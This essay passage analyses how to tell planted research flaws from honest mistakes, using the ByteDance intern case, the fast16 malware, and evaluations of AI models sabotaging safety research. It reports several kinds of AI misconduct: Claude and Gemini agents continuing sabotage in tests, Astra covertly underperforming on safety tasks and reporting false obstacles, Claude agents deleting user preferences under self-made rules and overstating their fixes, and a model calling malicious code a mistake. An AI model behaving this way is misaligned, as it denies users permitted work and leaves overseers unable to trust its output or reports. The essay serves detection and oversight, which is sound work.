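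This account comes from only one side. The intern repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the investigations, according to an unnamed company source in a Chinese newspaper. A Beijing court has accepted the lawsuit, which means only that it will hear the case. News outlets do not appear to have reported a judgment, so the tampering remains an allegation.

Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the damage was $10 million or more and involved 8,000 graphics processors. ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated", according to Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*. It also said that the intern's actions had not affected its commercial projects or its large models. A company has an interest in playing down such damage, but the sum ByteDance seeks in court is also much lower, at about a ninth of the rumoured $10 million.

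The reported harm was disrupted training and wasted computing, not a false conclusion. But a team whose training runs keep going wrong for no visible reason may well conclude, wrongly, that its method doesn't work.

### A program that altered calculations

fast16 is a malicious program from about 2005 that changed the results of high-precision calculation software. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne described it publicly in April 2026. Their report, SentinelLABS's *fast16*, compares the program's search patterns with a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more of the patterns, and the closest matches were three packages for engineering and simulation, used for work such as crash tests, structural analysis and environmental modelling.

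The program introduced small, systematic errors into such calculations. SentinelLABS believes the errors could have slowed research, weakened engineered systems over time or even contributed to a catastrophe. However, it has not identified all the target software and doesn't know which calculations the attackers wanted to spoil, so the damage is unknown.

fast16 also copied itself to other computers on the same network. A researcher who repeated a calculation on a colleague's machine could therefore get the same wrong answer and take it as confirmation. SentinelLABS point out that checking the calculation on a separate system would have foiled the sabotage. The second system had to be outside the infected network, just as a rewritten experiment has to avoid the first one's libraries and data files.

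Fast16 took about two decades to discover. Nearly ten years before the report, somebody uploaded its main file to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs, and only one of those programs flags it even now. The name "fast16" had appeared in a 2017 leak of US National Security Agency material, in a list of programs the agency's operators might find on a target's computer. On the podcast *What's Up with Tech?*, one of the discoverers recalls that several experienced analysts examined the program and none could quite tell what it did, so the team shelved it for a while.

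It is uncertain who made Fast16. The security expert Bruce Schneier believes, without offering proof, that it is almost certainly state-sponsored, probably American, and that its makers used it against Iran (*Fast16 Malware*, 2026). SentinelLABS infers that the developer was well funded and possibly had a government or military background, but does not name a country.

The program was almost certainly written as sabotage, because it hid itself, avoided computers with certain security products and altered numbers in other people's software. But all of this evidence comes from the program itself, and an engineer who had only the wrong results could easily have blamed a modelling error.

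### How often AI systems sabotage research

Kirk, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested four Claude models as research agents in a simulated AI company. They first gave the agents ordinary opportunities to undermine safety research and found no unprompted sabotage (*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*).

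Kirk and colleagues then placed each model partway through a task whose earlier steps, apparently the model's own, had already begun to undermine the research. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 Preview in none. In most of Mythos Preview's cases, the model's private reasoning did not match its messages to the user, which they interpret as a sign of covert sabotage.

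The 7% is the chance that Mythos Preview continues sabotage that someone or something else has started, so it can't be used as the share of experiments the model would sabotage. It is most relevant to long projects in which one agent takes over another's unfinished work.

*Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested Gemini models in 17 simulated scenarios that gave them an incentive to sabotage something. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. Many of these cases came from what the researchers call overeagerness. Some models noticed that a scenario was fictional and played the villain, while others pursued their assigned goal so hard that they ignored unstated limits.

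*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post about the same work, shows that the rate depends strongly on the set-up. A second AI model runs each simulation, and the rate rose to as much as 8% when the researchers told that model to provoke misbehaviour instead of just observing. In one scenario, a Gemini agent summarised a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. Removing one sentence about wiping the model's weights reduced the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%. Lindner and colleagues found that making scenarios more realistic and removing such nudges generally brought the rate close to zero.

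The DeepMind team also ran tests in the company's real codebases for alignment research, where an agent reviewing or writing code could weaken a safeguard. No Gemini model did so without special prompting. When the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview a hidden goal or encouraged it to act on its own initiative, it sabotaged the code more often in every test. Without this control, finding no sabotage could have meant only that the tests were unable to detect it.

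A finding from November 2026 is less reassuring. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI's researchers noticed that their model Astra added unnecessary steps to safety tasks, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. They then gave it matched coding tasks described as either safety research or research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist on tasks described as safety research, and about 16% on the others.

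A safety method can seem not to work because an agent implemented it half-heartedly, though this is not the same as planting a flaw in an experiment. Without the matched tasks, the 10% would only have suggested that the work was hard.

OpenAI's Marcus Williams says the team has no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks it more likely that Astra finds the tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by 50%, which seems to fit that explanation. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did not show the problem, so a problem absent in one model may appear in its successor.

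### What simulated tests can show

Simulated tests have advantages over waiting for incidents. They can show that a model will sabotage research under certain conditions, and they can show which models do so more often. Researchers can also change a test one sentence at a time to find out what triggers the behaviour.

Estimating a real rate from a simulated one is much harder. DeepMind's 2–3% applies to scenarios that researchers wrote to elicit sabotage. If one real task in 1,000 resembled these scenarios, and the model behaved the same way there, it would sabotage about one task in 40,000. The true figure could be far higher or lower, because nobody has counted how many real tasks resemble the scenarios.

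A count of zero also does not rule out rare sabotage. If a model sabotages 1 task in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that 300 independent tests show no sabotage. Researchers need about 3,000 clean tests to rule out that rate with 95% confidence.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In an earlier AISI study of older models (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*), Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. A preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases, respectively. The simulated software was realistic enough that models could hardly tell ordinary simulated tasks from real ones, but the sabotage scenarios were still easy to recognise, partly because the stakes were much higher than in everyday work.

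In Kirk and colleagues' newer study, Opus 4.7 Preview was the model that never continued the sabotage, but it also showed notably more awareness of testing than the others, so its 0% rate may reflect caution under observation. Awareness doesn't always make a model safer, though. Gemini sometimes concluded that a scenario was testing its ability to deceive and that it should pass the test.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that no number of such tests can rule out that a model sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

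### From a flaw to its cause

Suppose that 1 experiment in 1,000 contains a planted flaw and 1 in 10 contains an honest flaw that is equally serious. Among 100,000 experiments, there are 100 planted flaws and 10,000 honest ones. If reviewers are equally likely to find either kind, the chance that a flaw they find is a planted one is

$$P(\text{planted} \mid \text{flaw found}) = \frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.1} \approx 0.01$$

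or about 1%. Both rates are assumptions. Nobody has measured the first, and the second may be too low for some fields, given that 4 of the 12 civil-war papers contained serious errors. With honest flaws in a third of experiments, the chance falls to 0.3%.

The chance that a discovered flaw was planted also falls if saboteurs hide their work well. If reviewers catch half of the honest flaws but only a tenth of the planted ones, a flaw they find has about a 0.2% chance of being planted. The team is no safer, because the planted flaws that reviewers missed are still in the code.

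Other evidence can raise the odds of sabotage, which start at 1 to 100. The team multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the evidence turns up with planted flaws than with honest ones.

| How many times as often the evidence occurs with planted flaws | Chance that the flaw is planted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 3% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 30 | 23% |
| 100 | 50% |
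| 1,000 | 91% |

Evidence therefore has to be 100 times as common in cases of sabotage as in cases of honest mistakes before the two explanations become equally likely. Evidence that merely fits sabotage, such as a flaw in an important place, is far less than 100 times as common in cases of sabotage.

### Logs

Logs of what an agent did can be strong evidence of sabotage. They may show that it saw the correct result and then changed the calculation, or that it switched off a test just before adding the faulty line. Suppose a reader finds something suspicious in the logs of 80% of planted flaws and 2% of honest ones. Such a finding multiplies the odds of sabotage by 40, which raises a 1% chance to about 29%, so an honest mistake is still more than twice as likely.

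Sabotage can also be hard to detect from logs, because an agent's recorded reasoning doesn't always include the decision to sabotage. In most of the sessions in which Astra underperformed, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do so, and OpenAI's monitoring system did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

A reader can also mistake an ordinary bad choice for sabotage. Souly and colleagues had a language model check their transcripts for sabotage, and it flagged a small share. People reviewed a sample of the flagged cases and judged every one a false alarm, mostly because the agent had given a reasonable justification for a less than ideal choice.

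A public dispute in November 2026 involved both logs and an AI reader. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reported that users had accused Claude of sabotaging their work, including AI research, and that Anthropic denied training it to do so. The most detailed accusation came from Jake Kozloski, head of the AI matchmaking company Keeper. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) relays his account of the logs.

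According to Kozloski, a manager told Claude to keep all members' stated preferences about looks unless one hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within two hours, two of its helper agents labelled ethnicity and skin tone as protected traits and set them aside. Claude later told an engineer that skin-tone preferences would stay, but another agent deleted them, and Claude reported that it had fixed "two real problems". A month later, a different agent applied the same rule to a new task.

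If this timeline is accurate, the deletion was more than a slip, but that doesn't show that Claude meant to damage the product. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* reports Anthropic spokesman Edwin Arbus's explanation that Claude can be overcautious and cling to rules it has made up during long tasks, including in Anthropic's own work. Arbus also admitted that Anthropic had lowered the quality of Claude's answers about AI research for two days after launching its Fable 5 model, and called this a mistake.

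Both sides have an interest in having their version believed. The code threw out a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, which fits a clumsy rule better than a careful plan. A member who asked for light skin and blue eyes, for example, lost the blue eyes too.

The way Kozloski investigated also weakens the accusation. He told Google's model Gemini 4 Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, and Neon then summarised the timeline that he published. It would be fairer to ask the model to list every error without suggesting a culprit, and to include code by other authors. If the model describes their mistakes as sabotage too, its verdict on Claude is weak evidence.

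### Repeated errors in one direction

An author whose mistakes all favour the same conclusion looks more suspicious than one whose mistakes are scattered. Suppose an author makes five errors. If honest errors were equally likely to help or hurt the author's method, the chance that all five would help is $0.5^5$, or 1 in 32. If a saboteur's errors always help the method, this pattern is 32 times as likely with sabotage as with honest error. Prior odds of 1 to 100 that the author is a saboteur would then rise to 32 to 100, a probability of about 24%.

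But honest errors that help the author's method are more likely to go unnoticed. If 80% of the honest errors left in finished code favour the author, the chance that five in a row all do is $0.8^5$, or 33%. The ratio then drops to about 3 and the chance of sabotage to 3%. AI systems can have a similar bias without any plan to deceive, as when The AI Scientist v2 chose results by their test scores.

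A count of errors is also misleading when the errors share a cause, as when bugs in shared software weakened the baselines in the mixed-policy papers.

Errors that run against the author's interest are harder to explain by one-sided checking, and so is a difference between matched tasks, like the one OpenAI measured in Astra. Such a comparison is good evidence that the pattern is real, but it doesn't show the motive. OpenAI's own team can therefore accept the 6-point gap and still doubt that it was strategic.

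### Stated reasons

A team can ask the author to explain the flaw, but honest and dishonest authors often give the same answer. The ByteDance intern denied wrongdoing, as a guilty or an innocent person would. The intern's alleged motive, unhappiness with how resources were shared, is also weak evidence, since many employees feel the same way and very few tamper with code.

Confessions from AI models are no better. Drew Breunig, a software entrepreneur whom Soha quotes, notes that chatbots almost always apologise when challenged, even after a correct choice. If a model admits fault 90% of the time whether or not it did anything wrong, the admission has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence of wrongdoing. A model's innocent explanation can also be false. In another AISI test, according to Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans*, a Claude Mythos model wrote malicious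 code and then told people it was an innocent mistake.

Reasons an author recorded before anyone complained are more useful than reasons given afterward, because the author was not yet answering an accusation. In Keeper's case, the note that skin tone was "protected" explains the deletion better than any later apology.

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up if they are independent. Three such findings, each five times as common with sabotage as with an honest mistake, have a combined ratio of 125 and raise the chance of sabotage from 1% to 56%. A suspicious log entry, an AI model's summary of it and a colleague's alarm on reading the summary count as one finding, because the summary and the alarm both depend on the entry. Together they have a ratio of only 5, which raises the chance to about 5%.

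### Repairing the code or investigating the author

One response is to correct every flaw that could change a conclusion, whatever its cause. This is the right way to treat the result itself, which is equally wrong whether the flaw was planted or accidental, and the team can do it without proving what the author intended.

Trying to judge whether a flaw was planted can lead to many false accusations when sabotage is rare. Suppose reviewers find 100 serious flaws, one of them planted. An investigation that recognises 80% of planted flaws and mistakes 5% of honest ones for sabotage would make about five false accusations and have an 80% chance of catching the saboteur. Only about 14% of its accusations would be correct. People may also stop reporting their own bugs if their team treats every bug as possible sabotage.

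Repairing a flaw leaves any others in place, and whether it was planted affects how much to trust the author's other work. Suppose the author has written 20 other experiments. If 1 in 10 experiments contains a serious honest mistake, about two of these do. If the author is a saboteur who planted flaws in half of them, there are also ten planted flaws. When the chance of sabotage is 1%, the expected number of planted flaws is only 0.1, so honest mistakes are the stronger reason to recheck the code. The two reasons become equally strong when the chance of sabotage reaches 20%, which takes evidence about 25 times as likely to come from a saboteur as from an honest author.

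If the experiments are as long as the film-review program, reading the code for all 20 of them five times would take 1,000 hours. A team will rarely spend that long on a 1% chance of sabotage, but it might on a 20% chance, especially if a company will use one of the experiments to decide whether to release a model. Investigating intent is worthwhile when it could change that decision. The team should save the original code and logs before repairing anything, since the repair can overwrite the evidence.

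Readers outside the team can sometimes check the work directly, without settling the question of intent. In December 2024, days after news of ByteDance's lawsuit against a former intern, a paper with that intern as first of five authors won an award at NeurIPS, according to Yicai Global's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins global AI paper award*. The reported allegations concern the disruption of model training, not the results in this paper. Trying to reproduce those results would give a sceptical reader better evidence about them than either the award or the lawsuit.

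Investigating intent is more valuable when the author is an AI model, because the same model may have written code for hundreds of experiments. It is also easier in one respect, because a team can have the model write the same program 500 times with no memory of earlier attempts, which is impossible with a person. If the model planted the flaw in 6.2% of runs, as in DeepMind's budget scenario, 47 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing it again. At 0.2%, the team would need about 1,500 runs.

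A flaw that reappears may still be a mistake the model makes whenever it does that kind of task. To check, the team has to vary the reason for sabotage while keeping the work the same, for instance by describing a safety experiment as an ordinary engineering task. If the flaw appears equally often under both descriptions, the purpose of the research probably isn't causing it.

Auditors can also examine the model itself. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit methods on two harmless models and three that researchers had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only five models, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.
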